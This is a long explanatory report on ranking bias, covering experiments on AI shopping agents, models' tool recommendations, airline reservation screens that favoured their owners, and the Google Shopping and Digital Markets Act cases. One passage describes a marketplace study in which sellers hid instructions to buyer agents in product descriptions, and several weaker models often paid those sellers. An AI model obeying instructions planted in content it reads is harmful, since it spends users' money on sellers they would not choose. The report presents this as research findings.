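Experiments on shopping agents can compare the effect of a product's position on the page with the effect of a better price or rating. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They copied the listings from Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, and asked agents to choose a good product for a typical person. For each category they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the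 positions, slightly altering prices and reviews, and adding badges at random.

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns, with GPT-4.1 leaning towards the far left and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle. If Claude had a 4.5 percent chance of picking a product in the bottom right corner, moving that product to the middle of the top row would make Claude about five times as likely to pick it. The table shows how other changes would affect a product that starts with a 10 percent chance of being picked.

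| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents discounted advertising slightly but put a lot of trust in the shop's own endorsement badge, so the badge is a strong tool for self-preferencing by a shop that sells its own brands. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its influence. Replacing the page with a plain ranked list of data, a format a registry might use to answer an agent, also did little.

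Market shares also shifted when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, although no seller had changed anything. The model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster by the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports the same pattern of position effects that differ between models, a penalty for the sponsored label and a large gain from the shop's endorsement.

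These agents had no instructions about what the buyer wanted, so none of their choices was strictly wrong. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces and wrote each request so that exactly one product met every requirement and was also the best on every preference. Each marketplace had two versions with the same products and prices. One presented them neutrally, and the other used eight common commercial practices, such as sponsored placement, rankings that favour certain products, and charges that appear late.

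Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6 percent of attempts in the neutral shops and 17.3 percent in the others. To test the practices separately, the researchers ran GPT-5.6-Sol on a low reasoning setting in one shop. It bought the best product every time in the neutral version, 63 percent of the time with sponsored placement alone, and 75 percent of the time with biased ranking alone.

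This result fits with the penalty that Allouah and colleagues found for the sponsored label. The label slightly lowers a product's chance of being picked, but the position on the page that comes with it raises that chance by much more. Li, Epperson and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. At its normal position, agents had looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. In the new slot, they bought it in 48 of 60.

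The 17.3 percent figure is close to a worst case because the marketplaces used all eight practices at once and never promoted the best product. But a real shop has some interest in satisfying customers so that they return.

Newer models resist steering better. In the steered version of that shop, with low reasoning, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it in 12 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6-Sol in 52 percent. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol bought it in 90 percent. But in a larger shop, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol with high reasoning bought the best product in 90 percent of attempts in the neutral version and in none of 50 attempts in the steered version. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

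The researchers repaired much of this by having the agent pin down the user's objective before browsing and verify its decision before paying. This raised GPT-5.6-Sol from 0 to 80 percent in the large shop. The smaller open model Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4 percent with the same procedure, so the fix depends on a capable model.

### When sellers have agents too

In *CAVEAT* the shop is a set of pages, whereas Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives each business its own agent, which answers questions and makes offers. The experiments used up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. A customer's agent searched for, say, a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating, wrote to some of the businesses it found, and paid for one of the offers. Its instructions were to meet all the requirements at the lowest price.

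Search quality made a large difference to customers. When the marketplace gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary text search, customers did worse. When that search returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. A registry that returned more candidates would therefore not necessarily help users.

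The stronger models showed almost no preference for position in the search results but a very strong preference for offers that arrived early. Across the models, the first offer to arrive won in 60 to 100 percent of cases and the third almost never did. An agent that takes the first offer will miss a cheaper one that arrives a moment later. A marketplace that relays the messages could also steer agents by delivering its own affiliate's offers slightly sooner, which no audit of rankings would catch. The experiment used models from 2025, and agents that wait for several offers before comparing them should do better.

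### Cloud and software providers

Bias in the choice of software provider may matter even more, because a developer who accepts a model's suggestion can be tied to a database or cloud company for years. Blankenstein and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others, which found that models favour certain providers when generating code. *BiasBusters* itself shows how such a preference could begin, since a service that appears very often in the training text gets more requests.

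Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) records the software and services that leading models recommend. In its September snapshot, seven model configurations answered six versions of each question. In 28 of 161 categories, all seven had the same favourite. For package managers, which install code libraries, that favourite was pnpm. Its older rival npm appeared in all 42 answers but never came first. This agreement could mean that pnpm is better, so the tracker shows concentration more clearly than bias. Models also may not use the tools they recommend when they write code.

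The exception is coding agents, where the models' makers have products of their own. According to Latent Space, Anthropic's models tended to recommend Claude Code, OpenAI's models Codex, and Meta's Muse its own coding tool, though some OpenAI models recommended Claude. A company could instruct its model to favor its products, but the same bias could arise because the training data contains a lot of material about them. Outsiders cannot tell from the answers which explanation is right.

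*AgentProv* (2026) treats a model's preferences among tools as stable enough to help identify the model's family. It offers the model several equivalent tools, with the order shuffled and the descriptions matched in length, and records which ones it picks. If this works, models prefer certain tools even when the descriptions are equally good, so better descriptions alone would not remove the preference.

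### Sellers who write for the model

These biases can arise without anyone intending them. Developers gain little from a model that picks whichever email tool comes first, and a service can be at a disadvantage simply because it is missing from the training text. But once a bias exists, sellers can find it by trial and error and exploit it.

Allouah and colleagues tested this with a second AI model as a seller's adviser. It saw the sales of all eight products in a category and rewrote the description of one, and was told not to invent features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone case's share by almost 24 points with Gemini. The gains can be larger in tool selection. Li, Qiao and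 Gao cite earlier work by Faghih and others in which edits to a tool's description raised its use more than tenfold.

Sellers can also use dishonest tactics, which are at least easy to prohibit. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses in their marketplace claim false credentials, invent reviews, frighten customers about competitors or hide instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the dishonest business, most often when it used hidden instructions.

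Honest rewriting is much harder to regulate. A clearer description or a more natural field name helps the model use the tool correctly, but it also takes business from a competitor whose service may be just as good. A rule that banned rewriting that takes business from competitors would also ban rewriting that helps the model. An operator could instead rotate the order of the list and reword descriptions to see whether the model still picks the same tool. The operator would have to pay for these tests, while users and the sellers that the model passes over bear the losses from a bad choice.

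## Airline reservation screens that favoured their owners

In the 1970s, American and United began installing computer terminals in travel agents' offices. The terminals showed flights, fares and available seats, and could print tickets. American's system was SABRE and United's was Apollo. Both also listed other airlines' flights, because no airline flew everywhere and travel agents had little use for a system limited to one. But each system put its owner's flights first, a practice known as display bias, and travel agents tended to pick whatever came first on a list.

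By 1983 travel agents booked about 60 percent of airline flights, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The reservation systems SABRE and Apollo together handled 70 percent of the domestic revenue that travel agents booked. Most agencies used a single system, so an airline that wanted their business had to appear in every system. In 1984 Continental refused to pay the fees of PARS, a smaller system that TWA owned. It lost so many sales that it gave in after six weeks, according to GAO's testimony to Congress, *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988).

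### Why the first screen mattered

The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit gave an example of how simple it was to bias a screen in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985). A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it ranks Frontier's flight as though it left at 12:30 and lists United's first.

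The screen still showed the real departure times, so an alert travel agent could spot the more convenient flight. But it showed only eight flights at a time, and a penalty could push a good one onto the next screen, which the travel agent had to press a key to see. The judges thought the advantage looked small, but it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra ticket sales.

The Department of Transportation found in *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) that travel agents had a professional interest in finding the best flight, but worked under time pressure and often didn't search several screens. Travellers never saw the screen. If they later heard of a better flight, they would probably assume it had been full, and would not blame the travel agent or the system.

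Travel agencies also found it expensive to leave a system. The usual contract lasted five years, and an agency that broke it early owed most of the income the system's owner would have earned. According to Rezendes, only 1,107 of 24,693 subscribing agencies switched systems in 1986. The systems competed for agencies on price, and the Department of Justice later described evidence that some had paid agencies to sign up. Agencies could therefore get a good deal from a system whose bias hurt their customers.

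Someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight is in much the same position as those customers. The agent has no queue of people waiting, but it may not look far either, like the shopping agents that never got past the first page of results.

### American's defence

In 1983 American Airlines' president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display of its flights was the "competitive raison d'être" for building SABRE. American and United also argued that their profits were a fair return on innovation. This argument has some merit, since the airlines had taken a risk on systems that travel agents wanted, and without the prospect of extra sales they might have built them later or not at all.

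The size of the return weakens the defence. American put its annual return on SABRE at 18.8 percent, excluding the extra tickets it sold by owning the system. The Department of Transportation included those tickets and estimated the return at 69 to 130 percent, depending on how much profit they brought. Rezendes also doubted that the risk had been so great. In the mid-1970s only American and United had route networks large enough to make such a system worthwhile, and the government had awarded them those routes before deregulation.

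### What the 1984 rules required

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, issued rules that took effect in November 1984. Airlines that owned reservation systems could no longer use an airline's identity to select or rank flights. They had to disclose their ranking criteria to the airlines they listed and apply the same criteria to all of them. The Board did not prescribe a ranking formula. United challenged the rules in court and lost. The Seventh Circuit accepted that the Board could ban displays that tended to deceive a significant number of consumers, without proof that anyone had been deceived.

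The rules also required each system to charge every airline the same booking fee. Until then, owners had generally charged their closest competitors more. The change lowered some airlines' fees but raised others' by as much as 264 percent at Apollo and 600 percent at SABRE, according to GAO. By 1986 both systems charged about double what a booking cost them. The rules did not limit the fees, which the Department of Justice later described as uniform but still above a competitive level. The department had once proposed that systems charge airlines nothing and earn their money from travel agents, who could shop around for a system.

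### Ranking rules that looked neutral

The ban on bias covered only each system's main display, so some owners soon added a biased secondary display for travel agents. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over the Board's powers, persuaded them to stop and then prohibited such displays in 1992.

Ranking factors that named no airline were harder to police. In the 1990s United and US Airways were the main US owners of Galileo, the company that ran Apollo. Apollo ranked flights largely by how close their departure was to the time the traveller requested. This could favour large airlines, which offered connections through their hubs at many times of day, over Alaska Airlines, which had no hub network and relied more on flights that made stops but required no change of plane.

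| Option | Leaves | Arrives | Gap from requested time | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection through the owner's hub | 9:10 | 13:30 | 10 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Competitor's one-stop flight | 10:00 | 13:00 | 1 hour | 3 hours |

A ranking by gap puts the owner's connection first and a ranking by travel time puts the competitor first, though neither ranking uses the airline's name. Similarly, between Seattle and Burbank, Apollo could list Alaska's one-stop flight well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. Alaska estimated that the display could cost it $15 million a year.

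Frontier Airlines complained about how Apollo ranked connecting flights. It placed connections on a single airline above connections between two airlines, as most travellers would. But Apollo counted a small commuter airline that flew under United's code as part of United, so at Denver a propeller plane followed by a United flight ranked above a Frontier jet followed by the same United flight.

The factors had some uses. A traveller who has to leave at nine cares how close to nine a flight departs, and Galileo argued that travel agents would waste time if every one-stop flight came first, however inconvenient its departure. The travel agents' trade association disagreed, and complained that its members might have to go through five screens to find a better flight. The strongest evidence that airlines chose factors strategically is that American had asked for other systems to give less weight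 to travel time, and its internal documents showed that this factor pushed its flights down the list.

The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) set two narrow rules. Every system had to offer at least one display that did not favour single-airline connections, though it did not have to be the default. Systems also had to give weight to travel time when selecting flights, or rank flights without a change of plane above connections.

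The Department put off a third, broader proposal that would have required ranking criteria to be rationally related to what consumers wanted. It planned to enforce that rule only where a display was likely to hide much better flights and its criteria appeared designed to help the system's owners. This test would have caught new tricks without a new rule for each, but regulators would have had to judge what travellers wanted and what the owners intended. The regulators had earlier doubted that there was one best way to list flights, and the European Commission faced the same difficulty when it examined how Google ranked shopping services.

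### Did the ban on bias work?

In 2003 the Department of Justice told the Department of Transportation that the rules against bias appeared to have achieved their goals without significant enforcement problems. It was much more critical of the rules meant to weaken the reservation systems' market power, such as limits on contracts with travel agencies. The number of systems had fallen from six to four, and fees had kept rising.

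Controlling a reservation system still raised an airline's revenue after the 1984 rules. The owners estimated the increase at 9 to 24 percent before the rules and 9 to 15 percent afterwards. The Department of Transportation estimated 12 to 40 percent for the later period.

These figures do not show that the screens were still biased. The Department attributed the remaining gains to a "halo effect", the goodwill from a travel agency's continuing business with the airline that supplied its system. GAO listed other advantages unrelated to ranking, including more reliable information on the owner's last available seats. It had judged in 1986 that the data were too poor for a firm estimate. If these explanations are right, the ban may have removed bias from the rankings but left the owners with much of the benefit. An AI assistant's owner could likewise keep an advantage under a neutral ranking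 rule if its own services had fresher data or worked more smoothly.

The Apollo dispute is also evidence against the claim that enforcement went smoothly. The Department questioned the displays in August 1994, but Galileo kept them, and the new rules did not take effect until February 1998. If Alaska's estimate was right, those three and a half years of delay cost the airline more than $50 million. The Department could have brought an enforcement case against Galileo, as some airlines urged, but it preferred a clear standard for all systems.

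Some economists, including Boudreaux et al. (1992) in *Beneficent Bias*, opposed the rules altogether. The Department summarised several arguments against the rules: that a flight's position did not affect bookings, that bias reflected what travel agents wanted, and that other airlines could buy a better position. It found that experience had disproved these arguments. Its most persuasive reply was that the systems' owners would have little reason to sell better positions unless airlines expected those positions to increase bookings.

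### Why the rules ended in 2004

By the time the Department reviewed the rules again, the US airlines had sold their stakes in all four systems. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites, and some used web-only discount fares to bargain for lower booking fees. Travel agencies were winning shorter, less restrictive contracts. *Evolution of the Market for Air-Travel Information* (McAfee and Hendricks, 2003), a paper written for Sabre, which ran one of the systems, also argued that the market had become more competitive. Most of the rules lapsed on 31 January 2004.

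The sale of the systems removed the owners' motive to favour their own flights, but it created a motive to favour airlines that paid. Sabre and Amadeus, another system, told the Department that they should be free to sell preferential display. Opponents of the ban compared this to supermarkets selling shelf space. The Department answered that a shopper can see the whole shelf, but a traveller never sees the travel agent's screen.

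The Department of Justice had recommended keeping the ban on bias. The Department of Transportation agreed that reservation systems would probably bias their displays without it, and that consumers would suffer. It nevertheless kept the ban for only six more months, until 31 July 2004, because it expected the internet to make bias easier to detect and avoid. In a 2001 survey that Sabre submitted, however, only 13 percent of travel agents with internet access often used it to check for lower fares.

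### What replaced them

Protection then depended partly on private contracts. Larger airlines' agreements with Sabre forbid biased displays, according to *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy*, a post on the airline industry blog Cranky Flier. American, which had built SABRE and defended its bias before Congress, relied on such an agreement when it sued its former subsidiary over how a new display presented American's fares. A small airline would have less power to demand the same terms.

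In 2016, twelve years after the old public rule ended, a weaker one took effect. The Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) prohibits airlines and ticket agents from biasing online displays that cover several airlines unless they disclose the bias. *Minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the notice to appear clearly at the top of each set of search results. The regulations define a display as something presented to a consumer or another individual who arranges travel, so it is doubtful that they cover results only an AI agent reads. The user would learn of the bias only if the agent passed the notice on.

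The European Union kept its code of conduct. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009* (2009) replaced a 1989 code and still requires reservation systems to offer a neutral main display. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed to repeal it and move its still-relevant parts into a wider law on booking transport. The new law would cover sites that sell to travellers as well as platforms for travel agents, which the European Parliament's *Multimodal booking* describes as successors to the old systems. In its *Position Paper on MDMS*, the trade group Airlines for Europe (A4E) says it wants the revision to bring its members lower costs and more flexibility.

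According to the table in the European Commission's *Annex to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the proposal has a counterpart to the 2009 code's display rules but not to three of its other articles. These set out special duties for airlines that own a system, rules on personal data, and a requirement that each system vendor submit an independently audited report on its ownership and governance.

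## Google Search and the Google Shopping case

Like the airlines that owned reservation systems, Google ran a list on which its competitors needed to appear. Comparison shopping services such as Kelkoo and Foundem search many online shops and show where a product is cheapest. They relied heavily on Google for visitors. Google launched its own comparison service, at first called Froogle, in the United States at the end of 2002 and in Europe about two years later.

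### Promotion and demotion

Froogle did badly at first. An internal Google document from 2006 stated that it "simply doesn't work", according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.42 billion for abusing dominance as search engine* (2017). From 2008, Google showed its own product results in Europe in a box with pictures and prices, usually at or near the top of the ordinary results page. According to an internal Google email cited by the General Court, the EU's lower court, the aim was to "dramatically increase traffic".

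Rival comparison sites could appear only among the ordinary results, as plain blue links without pictures, where Google's algorithms could demote them. One of these algorithms, Panda, demoted sites with little original content, and comparison sites consist largely of other companies' product listings. The algorithms affected the great majority of the 361 rival services that Google had identified. In the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, rivals' visibility dropped suddenly after Panda's launch and had not recovered by the end of 2016. Google's own service shared many of the features that Panda penalised, but Google never applied Panda to it.

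Google's prominent display of its own shopping results and its demotion of rival comparison services each have an innocent explanation. Users may well prefer pictures and prices to links, and may not want a search engine to send them to another page of search results. The Commission objected to the combination, in which Google exempted its own service from the ranking criteria that demoted its rivals.

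### The Commission's evidence

The Commission opened its case in November 2010, after complaints from rivals, and almost settled it. Google offered three sets of commitments, and in 2014 the Commission told complainants that the third might be enough. Nineteen of them responded, and the Commission changed its mind. It issued its decision in June 2017.

In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries. The ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95 percent of all clicks on ordinary results, with about 35 percent going to the top result. The first result on the second page received about 1 percent. Even the highest-ranked rival comparison shopping service appeared, on average, only on page four.

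These figures alone do not prove that position matters, because the top result may get more clicks because it is the best one. The Commission therefore also relied on evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

| Country | Growth in traffic to Google's comparison service | Sudden drops at certain rival sites |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45-fold | 85% |
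| Germany | 35-fold | up to 92% |
| France | 19-fold | 80% |

The growth figures for Google's service are less dramatic than they look, because it started from a low base and any prominent box would have brought it visitors. The drops at rival sites are stronger evidence because they were sudden and the Commission could not explain them by other factors, but those figures are for particular sites, not the average rival.

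The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, based on the revenue of its comparison service in the 13 countries concerned. It gave Google 90 days to end the conduct and required it to treat rival services equally, positioning and displaying them by the same processes and methods as its own. Google could choose how to comply.

### How far order steers people

*The Power of Rankings*, a 2018 paper by the economist Raluca Ursu, tested whether the order of a list changes what people choose as well as what they click on. It used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in random order. Position strongly affected which hotels people clicked on, but not which of those hotels they booked. Lower-ranked hotels therefore lost bookings mainly because fewer people considered them.

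The best-known experiments on search rankings concern votes. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the first three, people in San Diego read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom they were unlikely to know. An imitation search engine gave everyone the same 30 results, linked to real web pages. One group saw pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the second at the top, and a control group saw a mixed order. The fifth experiment tested Indian voters during the 2014 national election.

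Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased order could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more, and that most people would not notice the bias if the top few results included a page favouring the opponent. The shift is the percentage increase in the number of people who support the favoured candidate. If 50 people in a group of 100 supported her before the search and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent, although only 10 of the 100 changed their minds.

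The experiments also differ from real elections in ways that probably enlarge the effect. Participants used a single source for one short session and stated their preference immediately afterwards. The results favoured one candidate far more heavily than a real results page probably would. The shift was smaller in India, where voters already knew the candidates. The experiments measured what a biased engine could do, and they provide no evidence that Google has biased its results on elections.

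The same researchers, with David Lazer and Christo Wilson, repeated the test in 2017 and found a shift of 39 percent, close to the 37.1 percent in their large online experiment of 2015. A warning about bias cut the shift to 22.1 percent, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8 percent. The shift disappeared only when the results alternated between the two sides, so that neither held the top of the page. This suggests that a disclosure label reduces the influence but leaves much of it in place.

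An independent team, Tim Draws and colleagues, got a different result in 2021. Their preregistered study covered five debated topics and showed people search results that were balanced overall but ordered with three levels of bias. Attitudes changed by similar amounts at every level. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the pages they read. This would fit with Ursu's finding if order works by affecting which pages people read, and has little effect once they have read widely. The evidence that order steers clicks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it steers opinions, and the Commission's case needed only the evidence on clicks.

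### What the courts decided

Google challenged the decision in the General Court, which in 2021 upheld the fine and nearly all of the findings. The court annulled one part because the Commission had not proved that the conduct could harm competition among general search engines, as opposed to comparison services. Google appealed and lost in September 2024.

Google's main legal argument was that the Commission was forcing it to give rivals access to its box. EU law lets a dominant company keep its own facilities to itself unless, among other conditions, rivals cannot do business without them. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024). Rivals already had access to the results page, and Google had given them worse conditions there than it gave itself, so the stricter test did not apply. Under this case law,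 rivals would find it easier to challenge an AI assistant that admits them and ranks them unfairly than one that never admits them, which could give the assistant's operator an incentive to exclude them.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), a dominant company does not generally break the law by favouring its own products. Google's conduct was illegal because of the characteristics of the market and the circumstances of the case, including rivals' dependence on its traffic. A regulator that wanted to use the ruling against the owner of an AI registry would first have to prove similar circumstances.

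Rivals have waited a long time for compensation. Foundem sued Google in London in June 2012, but the case could make little progress while the Commission was investigating. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025) still decided only which of the Commission's findings bind the British judges. The tribunal rejected Google's attempt to reopen much of the underlying evidence.

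### An auction for places in the box

Google complied with the 2017 order by keeping the box and letting rival comparison services bid for places in it. It made its own comparison service a separate unit, Google Shopping Europe, which also had to bid. A comparison service now places an advertisement for a shop and pays Google when someone clicks on it, and the shop pays the comparison service. The click takes the user straight to the shop. A small link underneath, beginning with "By", names the comparison service and leads to its site.

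Some of the figures looked good for Google. By September 2020, its advisers had counted more than 600 comparison shopping services placing advertisements for over 30,000 shops, and Google reported that 47 percent of clicks went to advertisements from companies other than its own shopping unit.

Rivals nevertheless called the remedy a failure. *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* (Hoppner, 2020) set out their case with data from 25 comparison services. Thomas Hoppner is a partner at Hausfeld, a law firm that has acted for services suing Google, so he and his data suppliers had an interest in the outcome. But the paper's central figures are specific, and Google itself supplied one of the most damaging, that only about 1 percent of users clicked on the links to comparison services. More than half of those links led to Google's own service, so less than 0.5 percent of clicks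 on the box led to the sites of all its rivals combined.

Visits from ordinary results also did not rise overall between June 2017 and June 2020, and fell by 1.5 percent on desktop computers. Rivals' profit on this traffic halved. Google had not changed the demotion algorithms. Hoppner also argues that many of the 600 services were marketing agencies that had set up a token comparison site to qualify for a discount scheme. Competition from Amazon and other large shops may explain some of the rivals' weakness, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of the remedy.

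An auction also favors a bidder whose parent company runs it. In a hypothetical example, a shop pays 50 cents per click. An independent service that bids 40 cents keeps 10 cents to cover its costs. If Google's shopping unit bids 45 cents, it keeps only 5 cents, but the other 45 go to its parent, so the group receives all 50. If the independent service raises its bid to 46 cents to win, it keeps 4 cents and Google collects the rest. Google undertook to run the unit as if it were a separate business, which would limit such bidding. Hoppner replies that Google does not need the unit to make a profit.

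The deeper problem was that rivals could bid to place advertisements in Google's shopping box, but Google's software still decided which products matched a search. Comparison services compete by making that decision, so rivals had become suppliers of advertisements to a service they wanted to compete with. A registry could produce the same result if it complied with an equal-treatment rule by auctioning its top places to outside tools and charging its own tools the same price.

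### Can a ranking be neutral?

The Shopping case grew out of a broader campaign for "search neutrality". Adam Raff, co-founder of Foundem, argued in *The New York Times* in 2009 that search results should be comprehensive, impartial and based only on relevance. Supporters reasoned that search engines had become as necessary as internet connections, so their owners should be no freer than internet providers to favour some sites over others. The General Court made a similar comparison in 2021, referring to the EU's rules on how internet providers carry traffic. Chilling Competition's *The General Court in Case T‑612/17, Google Shopping* (2021) criticises this reasoning because the judgments the court cited for a general duty of equal treatment concerned public authorities.

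The law professor James Grimmelmann gave the best-known reply in a 2010 essay, *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*. An internet provider can do its job while treating all data alike, but a search engine has to rank some pages above others. Its operator has to guess what each user wants, and one person who searches for "quiet hotel Lyon" may want a booking site while another wants a review or a map. There is no correct order from which to measure bias, so a neutrality rule would either forbid ranking or replace the search engine's guess with a regulator's. Publishing the ranking formula would also help sites cheat it.

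*The Google Shopping Decision* argues that any company should be free to choose its own ranking formula, and points out that the Commission had no evidence that Google deliberately demoted particular competitors. It appeared on Project DISCO, a blog run by a trade association that supported Google in court. The US Federal Trade Commission closed its own investigation of search bias in 2013, largely because Google's changes could plausibly be seen as improvements for users.

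Grimmelmann's objection is convincing against Raff's version of neutrality, but weaker against a narrower rule that lets the operator choose its formula and requires it to apply that formula to its own services too. The Commission took this narrower position in 2017 and stated that it did not object to Google's relevance criteria as such. In the invented scores below, the higher-scoring page comes first.

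| Ranking rule | Rival's page | Google's page | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 80 | 75 | Rival |
| 30 points off for copied content, rivals only | 50 | 75 | Google |
| 30 points off for copied content, everyone | 50 | 45 | Rival |
| The same, plus 20 points for pages that open inside Google | 50 | 65 | Google |

A regulator can condemn the rule that penalises only rivals, and let Google choose between the first rule and the third, without deciding whether copied content deserves a penalty. Enforcing the ban on self-preferencing therefore requires comparing how Google treats its own service with how it treats rivals, but doesn't require defining a neutral ranking.

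The last rule is harder to catch because, on paper, it applies to everyone, although only Google can earn the extra points. A preference for departures close to the requested time favoured airlines with hubs in much the same way. A regulator has to ask whether users value the extra feature, which requires some of the judgement that Grimmelmann thought regulators would make badly. It also has to decide whether a feature is a separate service or part of the search engine, and a currency converter, for instance, could be either. These questions are difficult, but much narrower than deciding the correct order of the whole web.

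Grimmelmann himself later proposed a limited duty in *Speech Engines* (2014). He compared a search engine to an adviser and argued that it may hold any honest opinion but should not give users results that contradict that opinion. This duty would protect users even where no rival exists, unlike the ban on self-preferencing. It would also cover a registry that ranked a hotel first for a commission, although proving what an operator honestly thinks may be difficult.

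### The Digital Markets Act case

The Shopping case took almost seven years to reach a decision and another seven to get through the courts. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was meant to make enforcement faster. It has banned Google from self-preferencing in ranking since March 2024, and the Commission does not have to prove that a particular breach harmed competition. The Commission opened an investigation that month and found a breach 28 months later, on 23 July 2026.

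The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) finds that Google favoured its own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games, as well as Google Maps. The fine was €460 million, about 0.13 percent of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover.

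*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's test. Google breaks the rule if it shows a service distinct from its search engine, third parties offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own more favourably. A group of results becomes a distinct service when users can filter and compare offers in it with a view to buying something, or when Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources instead of searching the web. Sports results fell under the rule because Google mostly took them from licensed data, and a solitaire game did because Google wrote it.

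This gives a usable answer to the question of where a search engine ends. It also covers the box from the 2017 case, since the Commission found that Google still favoured its paid product advertisements, the unit in which rivals had been bidding for places. The DMA sets a different standard from the earlier law, so the finding does not prove that Google disobeyed the 2017 order. But it supports the rivals' view that being able to bid in the auction did not amount to equal treatment.

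The decision makes no finding on AI Overviews, the written answers that Google puts above its results. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and talks continue. The test seems to fit some of these features well. If Google brought hotel booking in AI Mode to Europe in its US form, the feature would look like a distinct service, since users compare hotels there in order to book. A sentence in an AI answer that recommends one hotel would be harder to judge, because there may be no separate unit whose treatment can be compared with that of rivals.

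Google had 60 days to comply. It had already begun testing new displays for shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission described as substantial progress. But the *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which the European railways' association (CER) and other groups published on the day of the decision, called it an open question how compliance would work in practice.

### Paying to be the default

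The American case against Google, which the Department of Justice brought in 2020, went to trial over Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. A group of states also claimed that Google's results page hid specialised services such as travel and review sites, but Judge Amit Mehta dismissed that claim in 2023, before the trial.

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. In 2021 Google had paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla to be the default search engine, and about half of all US searches went through the browsers and devices that these contracts covered. Users can change the default in the settings, but few do. Bing, the default on Microsoft's Edge browser, had about 80 percent of searches there but only a small share of the market overall. Some of that gap must reflect the kind of people who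 use Edge. Stronger evidence comes from Google's own estimate in 2020 that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on Apple's phones if it lost the default there.

Being the default also helps a search engine stay the default. More searches give it more data on what users click, which improves its results, and better results bring in revenue to pay for the next contract. The European Commission had already acted against similar conduct in 2018, when it fined Google for requiring phone makers to pre-install its search engine and browser. The Court of Justice confirmed a fine of about €4.1 billion in July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026).

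Mehta's September 2025 decision on remedies was milder than the government wanted. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban could badly hurt the companies that rely on the payments. But he forbade exclusive contracts. Google may not stop a partner from also distributing a competitor's product, make payment for distributing one Google app conditional on distributing another, or require placement for more than a year in return for payment. It must also share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and sell them search results.

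These limits apply to Google's AI assistant, Gemini, as well as to search. Witnesses told the court that Google began paying Samsung in January 2025 to install Gemini on Samsung phones, in a deal much like its older search deals. Mehta wanted to prevent Google's search monopoly from extending to AI assistants, which he also treated as the most serious competition Google had faced in years. An OpenAI executive testified that access to Google's search data would help improve ChatGPT, and Google had turned down OpenAI's request for it.

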